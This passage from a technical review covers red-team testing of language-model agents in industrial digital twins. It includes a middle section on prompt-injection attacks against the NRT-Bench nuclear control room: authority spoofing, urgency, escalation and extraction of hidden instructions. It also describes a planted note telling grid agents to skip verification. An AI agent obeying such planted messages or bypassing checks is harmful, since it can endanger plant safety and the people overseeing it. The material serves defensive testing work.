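In *PLCWorld*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) connected generated control programs to simulated equipment whose sensors respond to the program's commands. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 84 per cent of the easy cases but only 25 per cent of the hard ones, in which separate jobs share equipment. Of the cases whose programs passed a basic check of format and connections, 37 per cent still ended in a failed task or a safety violation. In a typical failure, the program closes a gripper, waits for a fixed time and raises the lift. If the gripper is slow, even within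 its permitted range, the lift rises without the workpiece.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured comparable errors in industrial world models, which learn to predict a plant's next state from data without explicit equations. The rates above come from generated code, so they don't apply to these models.

### Testing the request

A red team can find some of these errors by writing requests with known defects. A contradictory request might ask for one machine in the first sentence and two in the last. An incomplete one might leave out the size of a buffer. A safe generator would return a question or state its assumption clearly, because choosing an answer without reporting it is dangerous.

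The doubled demand in the table came from this kind of request. According to the text, demand had doubled, but the starting model already included the increase. In all nine attempts, the agent doubled demand again. No agent asked about it, though nobody was there to answer. The agents did report their assumptions, so someone who knew the plant might have noticed the mistake by reading them. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira suggest having the agent list the ambiguities before it builds anything, but they haven't tested this.

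The error with the operator's break may also be partly due to an incomplete request. Opus made the error in all three attempts with the version of SimuLean used for the main comparison. It avoided the error in all three attempts when it wrote the same simulation in SimPy, a Python library, with instructions that defined "busy" as working on a part. Because the tool changed along with the instructions, the definition may not fully explain the difference.

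To test a generator that accepts sketches, the team can give it a sketch and text that disagree. The sketch might show inspection before packing while the text puts it afterwards. Hsu and colleagues' model outputs only code, not clarifying questions, so a separate check would have to compare the two inputs first. No published study seems to have tested a factory generator this way. *SimuGen* (2025), which turns diagrams into models for the simulator Simulink, reports that language models often produce invalid connections, many of which pass the first syntax check but fail when the simulation runs. A script that follows the wrong drawing would be harder to catch because it would run without an error.

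Changing the units is another easy test. A request with arrivals every 10 minutes and processing times of 8 minutes should produce the same factory as one that gives them as 600 and 480 seconds. If the generator copies the numbers without converting the units, the time in the system rises from 40 minutes to 2,400.

### Checks that need no correct answer

Extreme loads show whether a simulation stays within its limits. With the pump off and the drain shut, the tank's level must not change. If parts arrive every 7 minutes at a machine that needs 8 minutes for each, the queue must keep growing. If the queue stays short, the simulation is losing parts or processing them too fast. Both faults could go unnoticed in a brief run with light traffic.

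Conservation checks compare what enters a system with what leaves it and what remains. In 500 seconds the tank's pump delivers 5,000 litres and the open drain removes 3,000, so the tank must gain 2,000. If the code subtracts the drain's flow twice, the figures won't balance. But if it leaves out the drain, 5,000 litres enter, none leave and the tank gains 5,000, so the check passes.

Queues obey a similar rule, Little's law. The average number of parts in the system equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each part spends there. In the correct model of the machine, this gives 40/10 = 4 parts. In the model with the wrong arrival interval, it gives 17.1/15, or about 1.1 parts, which also satisfies the law. The check can be used to detect faulty bookkeeping, but not to determine whether the model matches the factory the user wanted.

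Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira's eight behavioural checks, which included conservation and Little's law, flagged 16 of the 30 silent errors. One specific rule caught 15 of these, all involving the operator's break. The researchers had written the checks knowing which errors had occurred. The checks also raised false alarms on 21 of the 207 valid models, mostly because Little's law doesn't hold exactly when a short run ends with a long queue. The researchers then planted 45 defects in correct models. The build-and-run gate rejected 4, the behavioural checks caught 11, and comparison with a reference model caught 32.

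Metamorphic tests apply a change with a known effect and check that the output changes accordingly. Doubling both the arrival interval and the processing time should double the time in the system, from 40 minutes to 80. Making this change in the faulty script doesn't reveal the mistake, because the time still doubles, from 17.1 minutes to 34.3. A better test doubles the values in the request, to 20 and 16 minutes, and generates a new script. If the generator copies the numbers correctly this time, the result is 80 minutes, which is far more than double 17.1, so one of the two scripts must be wrong.

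The test also has to change the part of the system that contains the fault. Doubling the tank's floor area doubles its filling time whether or not the code includes a drain. Shutting the drain should let the water rise from 1 metre to 2 metres in 200 seconds instead of 500, but code without a drain gives 200 seconds whether the drain is open or shut.

*Multi-Agent Specification-based Metamorphic Testing of FMU-Based Simulations* (2026) automates this work with language-model agents that derive the expected relations from written requirements, refine them and run the tests. It covers simulations in a standard package format that exposes only selected inputs and outputs, so a tester can't shut the drain if the package has no control for it.

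Testers may be wrong about how a change to a simulation's input should affect its output. For example, they may expect a second forklift to shorten waiting times in a factory, but it may lengthen them if the two forklifts block each other in a narrow aisle. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) notes that testers often guess such relations or extract them from data. Optimisation problems are an exception, because many of their relations can be proved mathematically.

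### Building the model twice

A person reviewing the generated model can catch only the errors they know enough to recognize. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026) uses "false summit" for a simulation that looks correct to its user but contains errors that only someone more expert would see. An independently built model provides a reference that doesn't depend on one reviewer's expertise.

Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira compared models written by Opus with a published model of a welding workshop that makes parts for offshore wind turbines. The published model, built by human experts, gave 4.84 working days for each turbine foundation. Three SimPy models that Opus wrote independently from a written specification gave 5.11 to 5.14 days, about 6 per cent more. The researchers traced the gap to an error in the experts' model, which reserved a crane in the wrong part of the building. After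 the correction, the experts' model gave 4.98 days, and nine new models that Opus built from the corrected specification were within 0.4 per cent of that figure.

The comparison was less independent than it sounds, because one of the original model's authors wrote the specification and the same language model built all the others. Models built from the same text can contain the same misreading, as the nine cases of doubled demand show. A program and its tests can also contain the same mistake. Kim and colleagues describe a program that passed its own generated checks but could never finish its task, because both the program and the checks required the receiving device to confirm that it had the workpiece before the gripper let go. In the simulated plant, the confirmation came only after release. A second model is more useful if a different person writes its specification from the plant's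 documents.

### Agents that choose the settings

Some language-model agents adjust an existing simulation instead of writing a new one. Xia built four for a simulated container where materials must mix evenly. One agent describes the state of the mixture, a second suggests what to change, and a third alters the input order or mixing intensity. The simulation continues with the new settings, and a fourth agent summarises the process. Xia evaluated the system only qualitatively, as a proof of concept, so there is no success rate to compare with that of an ordinary optimiser. He warns that if the simulation's description of the mixture is incomplete or distorted, the agents may choose settings that look plausible but are physically invalid.

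Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira describe a larger trial by Korth, Benfer and Lanza (2026), in which four agents set the parameters of a factory model. The trial covered seven tasks in one plant, each repeated 20 times. The system ran the agents' plans through a simulation but had no step for verifying the simulation model itself.

A red team can test that dependence by planting an error in the simulator. *SIRIS* (2026) does this with simulators of computer systems and asks language models to recommend a design. In 41 conversations, the model identified the simulator's limitation in its first reply but still chose a wrong design, and was still recommending a wrong one at the end. With a correct simulator, xAI's Grok 4.7 abandoned a sound recommendation 18 times after questioning valid measurements. A test of such an agent therefore needs some runs with a correct simulator and should score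 both the final decision and whether the agent mentions the flaw.

The welding workshop shows how an undetected error can affect a decision. Before anyone had found the crane error, one agent used its model to look for the bottleneck and identified the cutting station and the crane, which the faulty rule kept busy. It then used the same faulty model to search for a cheaper design and proposed 20 assembly beds and workers instead of 24.

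## Manipulated messages and language-model operators

An operator agent with a correct simulation can still make a bad decision if someone sends it a false message. The agent receives its instructions and the plant's data as one text, so it can mistake a sentence planted in a maintenance note for an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The tank's conventional controller is not vulnerable to it because it reads only numbers, but a planted sentence might cause the operator agent, which sets the controller's switch-off level, to raise that level.

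Lee and colleagues tested this in the simulated nuclear control room of NRT-Bench, which they published in June 2026.

### The control room

The plant is a text simulator with 11 subsystems and 14 process variables, such as coolant pressure and reactor power. One language model plays all five operators. The senior reactor operator has final command. The reactor operator runs the reactor side of the plant, the turbine operator runs the steam side, and the field operator carries out minor actions on site. A safety adviser reviews their decisions independently.

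A fixed rule sets the level of authority required for each action that would change the plant, based on the type of action, the equipment it affects and the plant's condition. A major adjustment to a safety system needs a higher level in an emergency than in normal operation, and the rule always blocks attempts to bypass such a system. The agents can't choose the level, so an attacker gains nothing by persuading them to call a major change routine. High-impact actions also need approval from a simulated human supervisor, which is another set of rules.

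At every step, the simulator recalculates the status of six critical safety functions, a concept from real nuclear practice. They are control of the nuclear reaction, removal of heat from the core, a working outlet for that heat, integrity of the coolant system, integrity of the containment building and control of radioactivity. Each function is intact, degraded or lost. The session ends as soon as one is lost, and the attack counts as a success. The attack success rate is the share of sessions that end this way. Success depends only on the state of the simulated plant, so nobody has to judge whether an agent's reply sounds harmful.

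The attacker has four channels. It can pose as an outsider such as a regulator, as a manager or maintenance worker, or as a supplier sending technical advice. It can also control an auxiliary program whose output the operators consult. It has up to ten turns, and after each one it receives a summary that includes whether a check blocked the message, which agents responded, how many alarms are active and whether any safety function changed. Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, writes the messages and uses each summary to plan the next message.

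The attacks belong to four families:

- Authority spoofing claims a rank or office that the sender doesn't hold.
- Urgency injection creates time pressure so that the operators skip their checks.
- Gradual escalation builds trust over several turns before making the dangerous request.
- Knowledge-driven extraction tries to obtain the agents' hidden instructions or use them against the team.

### Fresh attacks and replayed attacks

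Lee and colleagues ran two experiments whose success rates are not comparable. In one, the attacker wrote new messages for each model and adapted them to its responses. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini lost a safety function in 23.7 per cent of 574 sessions, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 in 37.5 per cent of another 574.

In the other, Lee and colleagues sent the messages from 149 recorded sessions, in their original order, to four models. Haiku lost a safety function in 8.7 per cent of the sessions, GPT-5.4-mini and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B in 11.4 per cent each, and Google's Gemma 4 26B in 12.1 per cent. Haiku did best here, although it had done worse than GPT-5.4-mini against fresh attacks.

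The most likely reason for the lower rates is that a recorded attacker can't adapt. If the senior operator refuses a request, a live attacker can try another approach on the next turn. A recording sends the message that followed the original team's reply, even if that message no longer fits the conversation.

The selection of sessions probably lowered the rates too. The replay set contains only sessions with at least three attacker turns, but Lee and colleagues say that almost all losses happen within the first three turns. Since a run ends when a safety function is lost, the filter removed every attack that had originally succeeded in one or two turns, and these may well have been the strongest attacks.

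A different mix of conditions doesn't explain the drop. If the success rates from the fresh attacks are applied to the mix of attack families in the replay set, the expected rates are 23.7 per cent for GPT-5.4-mini and 38.3 for Haiku. Applied to its mix of plant conditions and defences, they are 26.6 and 37.3 per cent. (These figures are arithmetic from the published tables, not results that Lee and colleagues report.)

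The origin of the recordings may explain why Haiku improved more than GPT-5.4-mini. The attacker produced some of them against a "seed" defender, which the published data suggest was GPT-5.4-mini. Under one combination of conditions, the attacker clearly failed in every recorded session. This fits GPT-5.4-mini's loss rate of 1.4 per cent under those conditions, but not Haiku's rate of 43.1 per cent. If GPT-5.4-mini was the seed defender, Haiku faced messages that the attacker had adapted to another model's replies.

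The replay compares models on identical messages, but those messages may suit some models' weaknesses better than others'. The fresh attacks are therefore the better guide to what a persistent attacker could achieve.

### Which attacks worked

The table shows the percentage of sessions in which each attack family caused the loss of a safety function.

| Attack family | GPT-5.4-mini, fresh | Haiku 4.5, fresh | GPT-5.4-mini, replay | Haiku 4.5, replay | Gemma 4, replay | Qwen3.5, replay |
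|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority spoofing | 37.8 | 54.2 | 22.6 | 16.1 | 12.9 | 6.5 |
| Gradual escalation | 29.2 | 50.3 | 4.9 | 12.2 | 7.3 | 12.2 |
| Urgency injection | 18.9 | 34.5 | 8.3 | 4.2 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Knowledge-driven extraction | 9.0 | 10.6 | 13.8 | 3.4 | 10.3 | 6.9 |

Among fresh attacks, authority spoofing worked best against both models. The models differed especially widely when the attacker impersonated the plant manager to obtain a high-impact action. This attack succeeded in 24.2 per cent of sessions against GPT-5.4-mini and 50.0 per cent against Haiku.

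The replay percentages come from only 29 to 48 sessions per family. GPT-5.4-mini's 22.6 per cent for authority spoofing is 7 sessions out of 31, and Qwen's 6.5 per cent is 2. The ranking would change if a few sessions had ended differently.

Replay should weaken gradual escalation most, because escalation relies on the earlier replies. It did for GPT-5.4-mini, where escalation fell from 29.2 per cent to 4.9. For Haiku, however, urgency injection fell by a larger factor, from 34.5 per cent to 4.2, so the loss of adaptation can't be the only cause.

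Fresh attempts to hide alarms about the pressuriser, the vessel that regulates coolant pressure, succeeded 7.8 per cent of the time against GPT-5.4-mini and 14.1 per cent against Haiku. Lee and colleagues attribute these low rates to a software lock that prevents anyone from silencing certain alarms. But in the replay, attempts of this kind succeeded against Gemma in 7 of 18 sessions. The lock should protect every model equally, so the low rates for GPT-5.4-mini and Haiku were probably due in part to how those models responded.

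### Guardrails and the safety adviser

A guardrail is a check outside the model that can block or alter an input or action. NRT-Bench has ten layers of guardrails, including ones that check the sender's signature, require a second person to approve high-impact actions, and require a citation of the relevant procedure.

In the experiment with fresh attacks, Lee and colleagues switched the whole stack on or off, included or removed the safety adviser, and started the plant in normal operation or with a small reactor coolant leak. This gave eight combinations for each model, with about 72 sessions in each. The table shows the percentage of sessions that ended in a loss.

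| Starting condition | Guardrails | GPT-5.4-mini, no adviser | GPT-5.4-mini, adviser | Haiku 4.5, no adviser | Haiku 4.5, adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Off | 26.4 | 18.1 | 38.2 | 33.3 |
| Normal | On | 20.8 | 1.4 | 33.3 | 43.1 |
| Leak | Off | 23.6 | 40.3 | 40.8 | 33.3 |
| Leak | On | 29.2 | 29.2 | 44.4 | 33.3 |

The models differed most in normal operation with the guardrails and adviser present, where GPT-5.4-mini lost a safety function in 1 of 72 sessions and Haiku in 31 of 72. Lee and colleagues conclude that the same defence can help one model and harm another. The attacker wrote new messages for each model, so differences in the attacks may account for part of the gap, although the paper describes the attacks as identical.

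The evidence that the defences helped GPT-5.4-mini under these conditions is stronger than the evidence that they harmed Haiku. With 72 sessions per combination, two results can differ by about 15 percentage points by chance. In normal operation, adding the adviser to the guardrails lowered GPT-5.4-mini's rate by 19.4 points, which exceeds that margin, and raised Haiku's by 9.8 points, which falls within it. Averaged over all conditions, Haiku lost a safety function in 36.4 per cent of sessions without guardrails and 38.5 per cent with them, a difference that chance can also explain.

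GPT-5.4-mini's benefit from the guardrails also came mostly from one combination. Its average loss rate fell from 27.1 per cent without guardrails to 20.2 per cent with them, but excluding that combination, which had a loss rate of 1.4 per cent, raises the average with guardrails to 26.4 per cent.

With the adviser, the average across the table's columns fell by a similar amount for both models, from 25 to 22 per cent for GPT-5.4-mini and from 39 to 36 for Haiku. During the leak with guardrails off, however, GPT-5.4-mini did worse with the adviser, at 40.3 per cent compared with 23.6 without it. The results therefore don't support a simple rule that the adviser helps GPT-5.4-mini and harms Haiku.

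Lee and colleagues suggest that guardrails are less effective with Haiku because they act on structured output, such as a formal action request, and Haiku may put more of its harmful replies in ordinary prose. They haven't tested this explanation, and it is incomplete because prose can't change the plant unless it leads another agent to act.

The explanation for the adviser's behavior is easier to accept. In the logs, an adviser played by Haiku approved many authority-spoofing requests that one played by GPT-5.4-mini opposed. The adviser is the same model as the operators it reviews, so a message that misleads one may mislead the other. A human team would have a similar problem if the person checking a suspicious order had the same reasons to trust its sender as the person who received it.

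### Losses that need no attacker

A safety function lost during an attack may have been lost for another reason. The coolant leak sets off alarms and degrades the coolant system by about the 80th step of the simulation, and a team that responds badly might lose a safety function even without an attack. Lee and colleagues record failures without an attack separately but publish no rate for them.

Without that rate, the effect of the leak is hard to interpret. GPT-5.4-mini's average loss rate was about 17 per cent in sessions that began normally and 31 per cent in those with a leak. The leak may have made the team easier to manipulate, or the team may simply have handled the leak badly. Haiku's rates, 37 and 38 per cent, hardly differed. The simulator attributes each loss to a message, but this doesn't prove the plant would have stayed safe without the message.

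Running the same scenarios with no messages would provide the missing baseline. Running them again with harmless messages would show whether the extra traffic alone distracts the agents.

Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, show how often agents can fail without an attacker. They simulated a chemical reactor and distillation column and injected equipment faults, such as a failed pump, in 20 scenarios. The plant stopped in 18 scenarios with no agent to intervene, and in 9 when GPT-5 nano could choose actions and the software checked only that each command was valid. If a red team had sent messages during those 9 runs, it might have wrongly blamed the messages for the stops.

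The table shows how many of the 20 scenarios ended in a stop under each way of checking the agent's proposals. The two columns are not a fair comparison of the models, because GPT-5 nano could decide again every five minutes while a fault lasted, whereas Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model, acted only after certain events.

| Check on the agent's proposal | GPT-5 nano | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
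| Valid command only | 9 | 13 |
| Review by the same model | 11 | 15 |
| Fixed rules about evidence, authority and procedure | 5 | 7 |

When the same model reviewed proposals, there were two more stops in each case. Each scenario ran only once per setting, so chance could explain the increase, but there was no sign of a benefit. The reviewer let through some proposals that led to a stop and rejected others that could have helped. This matches what happened with Haiku's safety adviser, though here nobody was trying to mislead the reviewer. The agents also had an easier job than they would in a plant, because the simulated clock stopped while they worked on an answer.

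### Do the models have different weaknesses?

In the replay, 50 of the 149 sessions defeated at least one model and none defeated all four. Lee and colleagues conclude that the models' vulnerabilities are nearly disjoint, meaning few attacks work against more than one model. But each model failed in only about one session in ten, so shared failures would be rare even if the failures were independent.

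The expected overlap is easy to calculate. GPT-5.4-mini failed in 17 sessions, Haiku in 13, Gemma in 18 and Qwen in 17. Suppose that one model's failure on a session makes another's neither more nor less likely. Then the expected number of sessions that defeat at least one model is

$$149\left[1-\left(1-\tfrac{17}{149}\right)\left(1-\tfrac{13}{149}\right)\left(1-\tfrac{18}{149}\right)\left(1-\tfrac{17}{149}\right)\right]\approx 55$$

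and the expected number that defeat all four is

$$149\times\tfrac{17}{149}\times\tfrac{13}{149}\times\tfrac{18}{149}\times\tfrac{17}{149}\approx 0.02$$

The same assumption gives the other expected values in this table. They are arithmetic from the published counts, not figures from the paper.

| Sessions that defeated | Expected if failures are independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| At least one model | 55 | 50 |
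| Exactly one model | 46 | 37 |
| Two or more models | 9 | 13 |
| All four models | 0.02 | 0 |

The lack of a session that defeated all four models is therefore not evidence that the models have different weaknesses. If no two models had failed in the same session, 65 sessions would have defeated exactly one model each. Instead, slightly more sessions than expected defeated two or more models, though the excess is small enough that it could be due to chance.

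Each model processed each recording only once, so the results are consistent with two explanations. GPT-5.4-mini might have a stable weakness that makes it fail on the same 17 sessions every time, while Haiku has an unrelated weakness that makes it fail on its own 13. Or every model might have some chance of failing on most sessions, in which case the same model would fail on a different set next time.

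Replaying every session ten times could show whether GPT-5.4-mini's failures reflect a real weakness. If it failed nearly every time on the same few sessions, the weakness would be real. If its failures moved from session to session, the differences between the models in a single run would mostly be luck. An owner choosing a model for the attacks most likely at a particular plant needs to know which is true.

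### A panel with a veto

Lee and colleagues calculate that a panel of the four models, in which any member could veto an action, would have reduced the success rate on these sessions to zero. They describe this as an upper bound on the benefit, because they didn't build the panel.

A panel can work even if its models fail at random rather than having stable, distinct weaknesses, provided that they don't fail together. The replay can't show whether panel members would fail together, because each model ran its own simulated plant and the conversations could diverge after the first reply. Panel members would judge the same proposal on the same evidence, so their errors might coincide more often than in the replay.

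A veto can also stop an action that the plant needs. During the coolant leak, the operators are expected to authorise safety injection, which pumps water into the reactor. An attacker could prevent this by misleading only one member of the panel. Lee and colleagues mention the risk that an attacker might target the weakest member, as well as delay, cost and the difficulty of settling disagreements.

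An overly strict veto can stop a language-model operator from repairing a power grid. In *SiLR* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-14B operated a simulated grid that already had overloaded lines and could be repaired only in several steps. With no check on its actions, the agent recovered the grid in 1 of 21 runs. When a simulator rejected every action that didn't remove all the overloads at once, the agent recovered the grid in none. When the simulator accepted partial improvements, provided that no new line became overloaded and no existing overload grew by more than a small tolerance, the agent recovered the grid in all 21.

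These runs had no attacker, and the simulator matched the grid exactly. But they show that an action can be the right next step even if it leaves the system unsafe. A cautious panel might veto such an action without being misled.

### How far the control room's results reach

NRT-Bench uses a text simulator, so its numbers don't describe reactor physics. The simulated plant has only 14 variables, and each alarm depends on just one. A single language model plays the whole crew, whereas real operators have training, physical controls and colleagues who don't all reason in the same way.

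Lee and colleagues tested two of their four starting conditions, leaving out a station blackout and a ruptured steam-generator tube. They also used a single random seed and acknowledge that the largest differences need confirmation with more seeds. All four models were small by current standards. Larger or newer models might resist manipulation better, but the study did not test this.

The attacks may be weaker than those a real intruder could devise, because the attacker received only limited summaries. Lee and colleagues did not run the version in which the attacker sees the whole plant state and all the agents' messages. An intruder with a stolen copy of the twin would have that information.

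### Grid agents with another source of evidence

Newer models did much better in *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Qianxue Xia, 2026), a study of solar power, but they could also check what they were told. The study simulated a local electricity network with 26 solar installations. The agent had to decide whether some installations could send more power into the network without pushing the voltage more than 5 per cent above its normal value.

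The attacker falsified the data from the solar installations so that the estimated voltage looked safe. The agent could also read customers' smart meters, which the attacker couldn't alter, or try up to half of the requested increase first. It could then approve the request in full or in part, reject it, or pass it to a person.

A simple script that relied on the estimate carried out all 29 unsafe requests. Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 received the same requests under two versions of the attack, 174 decisions in total, and never pushed the voltage past its limit. With this many trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 2 per cent. The agents usually read the meters without being told to, detected that the readings were higher than the estimate, and reduced or refused the request.

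Xia then planted a note telling the agents that they didn't need to verify the data. Haiku approved two of the 29 unsafe requests in full without reading any meters. Sonnet approved one after reading 12 meters, none where the simulation predicted the largest voltage rise. Opus approved none. One short message could therefore stop a check that the agents had otherwise made on their own, though it did so in only 3 of 87 decisions.

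An accidental error in the network's records caused more trouble than the note. Electricity networks carry power on three separate phases, and in these cases the records listed a solar installation on the wrong phase. With no attacker involved, Haiku exceeded the voltage limit on 4 of 23 unsafe requests, Sonnet on 1 and Opus on 0. When Xia added a checking procedure to the prompt, the counts changed to 1 for Haiku, 4 for Sonnet and 2 for Opus. These differences could be due to chance, so the experiment gives no evidence that the procedure solved the problem.

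The agents were also cautious when the data were correct and the request was safe, releasing only 68 to 76 per cent of the power requested. An agent that refused every request would never exceed the limit, so a red team needs to measure useful work as well as failures.

These results don't show that newer models have solved the problem found in NRT-Bench. Qianxue Xia's agents faced false data and one planted note, not an attacker who could reply up to ten times, and the attacker did not adapt to the agents' checks. The agents also had evidence the attacker couldn't alter. A useful next test would be to run the same attacks on both generations of models, with and without the meters.

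### Rates that measure something else

Some studies of grid agents under attack measure whether software enforces its rules, not whether the language model resists manipulation. In *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026) connected language models to a digital twin of the Greek transmission grid. Their 118 tasks included 12 families of adversarial inputs, such as misleading requests and manipulated measurements. Software outside the models limited them to approved tools and required a person's approval for any action with side effects.

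The software's rules held in all 1,416 runs across four language models. When Mylonas and colleagues removed the software layer, all 45 runs that required approval went ahead without it, so the safeguard came from the software rather than the model. However, the results show only that the system followed the approval procedure. A person could still approve a harmful action after reading a convincing message.

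*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) tests a simulator-based check on actions proposed for a simulated grid. The proposals came from a random generator, not a language model. For the attack condition, Rafy set the generator to choose an unsafe action 84 per cent of the time, and 421 of 500 proposals (84.2 per cent) were unsafe. This rate is a setting of the experiment, as Rafy states, and does not measure how often an attacker could mislead a real agent.

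There is less evidence on building control. Zhou and colleagues also tested their check in CityLearn, a simulator of energy use in buildings, and again found that accepting partial improvements allowed recovery where an all-or-nothing rule did not. That experiment concerned the check more than hostile messages. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026), a review of heating, ventilation and air conditioning, lists inconsistent reasoning, faulty generated control logic and slow responses among the known failures, and calls for field-validated benchmarks.

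## Checking whether a failure in the twin would occur in the plant

An attack may flood a simulated tank only because the simulation gets something wrong. This is a false failure, meaning one that occurs only in the simulator. A twin can also mislead testers through a missed failure, which the plant would have but the simulator can't show.

Leaving a delay out of the twin can also make it miss a failure that would occur in the plant. Suppose the tank has a motorised valve on its inlet pipe as a last defence, and a separate sensor signals the valve to close when the water reaches 2.9 metres. The real valve responds only after the signal has lasted 30 seconds, so that brief electrical disturbances don't trip it. The twin omits this delay and closes the valve at once. If the pump sticks on while the drain is shut, the simulated water stops at 2.9 metres. The real water keeps rising at 5 millimetres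 a second and spills over the rim at 3 metres after 20 seconds, 10 seconds before the valve responds.

Suppose an attacker wants to empty the tank, which feeds the sprinklers. With the pump running and the drain open, the attacker repeatedly orders the valve to close for 20 seconds at a time, with 10 seconds between orders. In the twin, water enters only a third of the time, and the level falls from 1 metre to zero in twelve and a half minutes. The real valve never moves, so this failure would not occur in the plant.

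Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) describe the same two errors in tests of automated driving in *SimFusion*, and also consider missed failures the more serious. These errors make an automated search drop promising scenarios or pursue worthless ones.

### Why a search finds the simulator's defects

A falsification search looks for scenarios with a low robustness value, the margin by which a run meets its requirement. The twin's value for a scenario x is the plant's value plus the twin's error, e:

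$$\rho_{\text{twin}}(x) = \rho_{\text{plant}}(x) + e(x)$$

A scenario can score low because the plant is weak there or because the twin's error is large and negative, and the search can't distinguish the two. Suppose the search tries 1,000 scenarios, the real tank would stay 30 centimetres below its limit in all of them, and the twin's errors vary randomly with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. The most negative of 1,000 such errors is typically about -32 centimetres, so the worst scenario scores about -2 centimetres and the search reports a failure that wouldn't occur in the plant.

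The twin's errors are also likely to be larger in the extreme conditions where the search gets its best scores. Engineers validate a twin against plant records, which mostly cover normal operation, and *Artificial Intelligence and Modeling & Simulation* (Feldkamp, Giabbanelli and David, 2026) notes that the results of learned models can quickly worsen far from their training data. Limiting the search to physically possible conditions doesn't solve this, because a possible condition, such as a seized drain, may still be missing from the records.

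Some false failures come from the program that generates the simulation. *AutoMOOSE* (2026) describes AI agents that simulate how the internal structure of materials changes. Of 25 benchmark tasks, 15 passed every check. The paper traces two kinds of failure to the generator, so these failures reveal nothing about the materials. In one, the generator entered placeholder constants instead of the properties of copper. In the other, the time steps it reused from two-dimensional simulations were too large for three-dimensional ones.

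### Replaying and varying the scenario

The quickest check is to rerun the scenario with the same software versions and random seed. If the failure doesn't recur, the log is incomplete or the software behaves differently from run to run. The team then repeats the run several times with different seeds to see how often the failure occurs, especially if the run involves a language model. Halving the simulation's time step is another quick test, since a flood that disappears with smaller steps was probably a calculation error.

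When a red team finds a failure on a surrogate, it needs to replay the failure on the original simulation. If the failure doesn't recur, the tool ARIsTEO improves the surrogate. Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025), in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, instead add a constraint that excludes the false failure before they search the surrogate again. Otherwise, the search could keep returning to the same defect. The red team should still record the excluded scenario, because it shows where the surrogate is wrong.

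Next, the team changes the scenario slightly. If lowering the tank's reading by 40 centimetres causes a failure, lowering it by 39 or 41 should too. A failure that occurs only at exactly 40 may be a numerical accident, although some real failures also need precise timing.

The team should vary the twin's uncertain settings as well as the attack. For example, with the pump stuck on and the drain shut, the tank overflows if the valve's delay is longer than 20 seconds. If the delay is unknown, an engineer can measure it with a stopwatch, which is more informative than running more simulations.

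### Running it on another simulator

A second simulator can expose errors specific to the first. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) used two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, to test a system that warns drivers about pedestrians. The researchers searched for dangerous scenarios in each simulator and replayed 400 from each search in the other.

Of 229 failures found in the PreScan simulator, only 78 recurred when replayed in Pro-SiVIC. In 106 of the other 151, the car and pedestrian no longer came close enough to count as a critical encounter, so the difference lay in how the simulators moved them. Replays in the other direction agreed much better, with 212 of Pro-SiVIC's 236 failures recurring in PreScan. These differences appeared even though the scene was deliberately very simple, with no buildings or pedestrian shadows.

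Of 171 scenarios that the warning system passed in PreScan, 38 failed when replayed in Pro-SiVIC. A team that replays only failures can remove false alarms but will never find missed failures, so it should also replay some passing runs at every stage.

When two simulators give different results, the difference doesn't show which one is right. Two simulators built from the same specification may also agree because both omit the valve's delay. A more detailed simulator helps only if it models the part in dispute.

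Detailed simulators are slow, so Sorokin and colleagues tried to use theirs only where a simple simulator might give a different outcome. They ran sample scenarios in both and trained a classifier to predict when the outcomes would agree. Their search then used the simple simulator where the classifier predicted agreement and the detailed one everywhere else. In the same amount of time, it found on average 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as a search that used only the detailed simulator, with 31 per cent fewer detailed runs. The failures were confirmed in the detailed simulator, not on a road.

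### Connecting the real controller

The next step is to replace the simulated controller with the real one and keep the process simulated. This tests the program that will run in the plant, including its timing and its response to malformed messages. If the team also connects the tank's real valve motor, the 30-second delay will appear even though nobody wrote it into the twin.

The sandbox in *Sandbox-Enabled Digital Twin for Cyber-Physical Systems*, published in June 2026, can partly check whether a failure in the twin would occur in the plant, because it runs unmodified controller software on an emulated processor that stands in for a small Raspberry Pi computer. In the demonstration, OpenPLC, an open-source industrial controller, was connected to a simulation of a standard research model of a power grid with 14 connection points. The controller read one generator's frequency and electrical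 power over an industrial network protocol and sent back commands for the generator's mechanical power.

Three seconds into the 60-second run, the simulator added a 20-megawatt load at a distant point in the grid. The researchers recorded the generator's response and, on the same clock, the controller's processor activity, system calls (its requests to the operating system), disk use and network traffic. The system calls and network traffic followed the controller's regular cycle of reading, calculating and writing. The disk was almost idle. Occasional spikes in processor activity didn't coincide with events in the grid, so the researchers attributed them to the operating system.

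These records could help a red team notice that an attack has disturbed the controller before the grid shows any effect. But the demonstration included no attack or injected fault and found no defect. The researchers leave fuzzing for later studies. An emulated processor's timing may also differ from that of real hardware. The simulator's default settings controlled all the other generators.

### A limited trial in the plant

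A plant trial doesn't have to recreate the disaster. To check the tank's valve, an engineer can order it to close when the water is at 1 metre and the drain is open. A 30-second delay then raises the water by only 6 centimetres. If no harmless trial is possible, the team can test only as far as the real controller and must report that nobody has confirmed the failure in the plant.

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested whether failures in simulation also occurred on a test track. They built a digital twin of part of a Californian test site and simulated a self-driving car turning right while a pedestrian hesitated in the road. A run failed if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other. The team chose seven scenarios, two of which had failed in simulation, and ran them 23 times with a real car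 and a pedestrian dummy.

The two scenarios that failed in simulation were unsafe in 5 of 8 track runs, including one collision. The five that passed in simulation were safe in 14 of 15 track runs. In the exception, the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation. One of the two failing scenarios was unsafe in two track runs and safe in two, so a team that ran it only once could easily have dismissed the failure.

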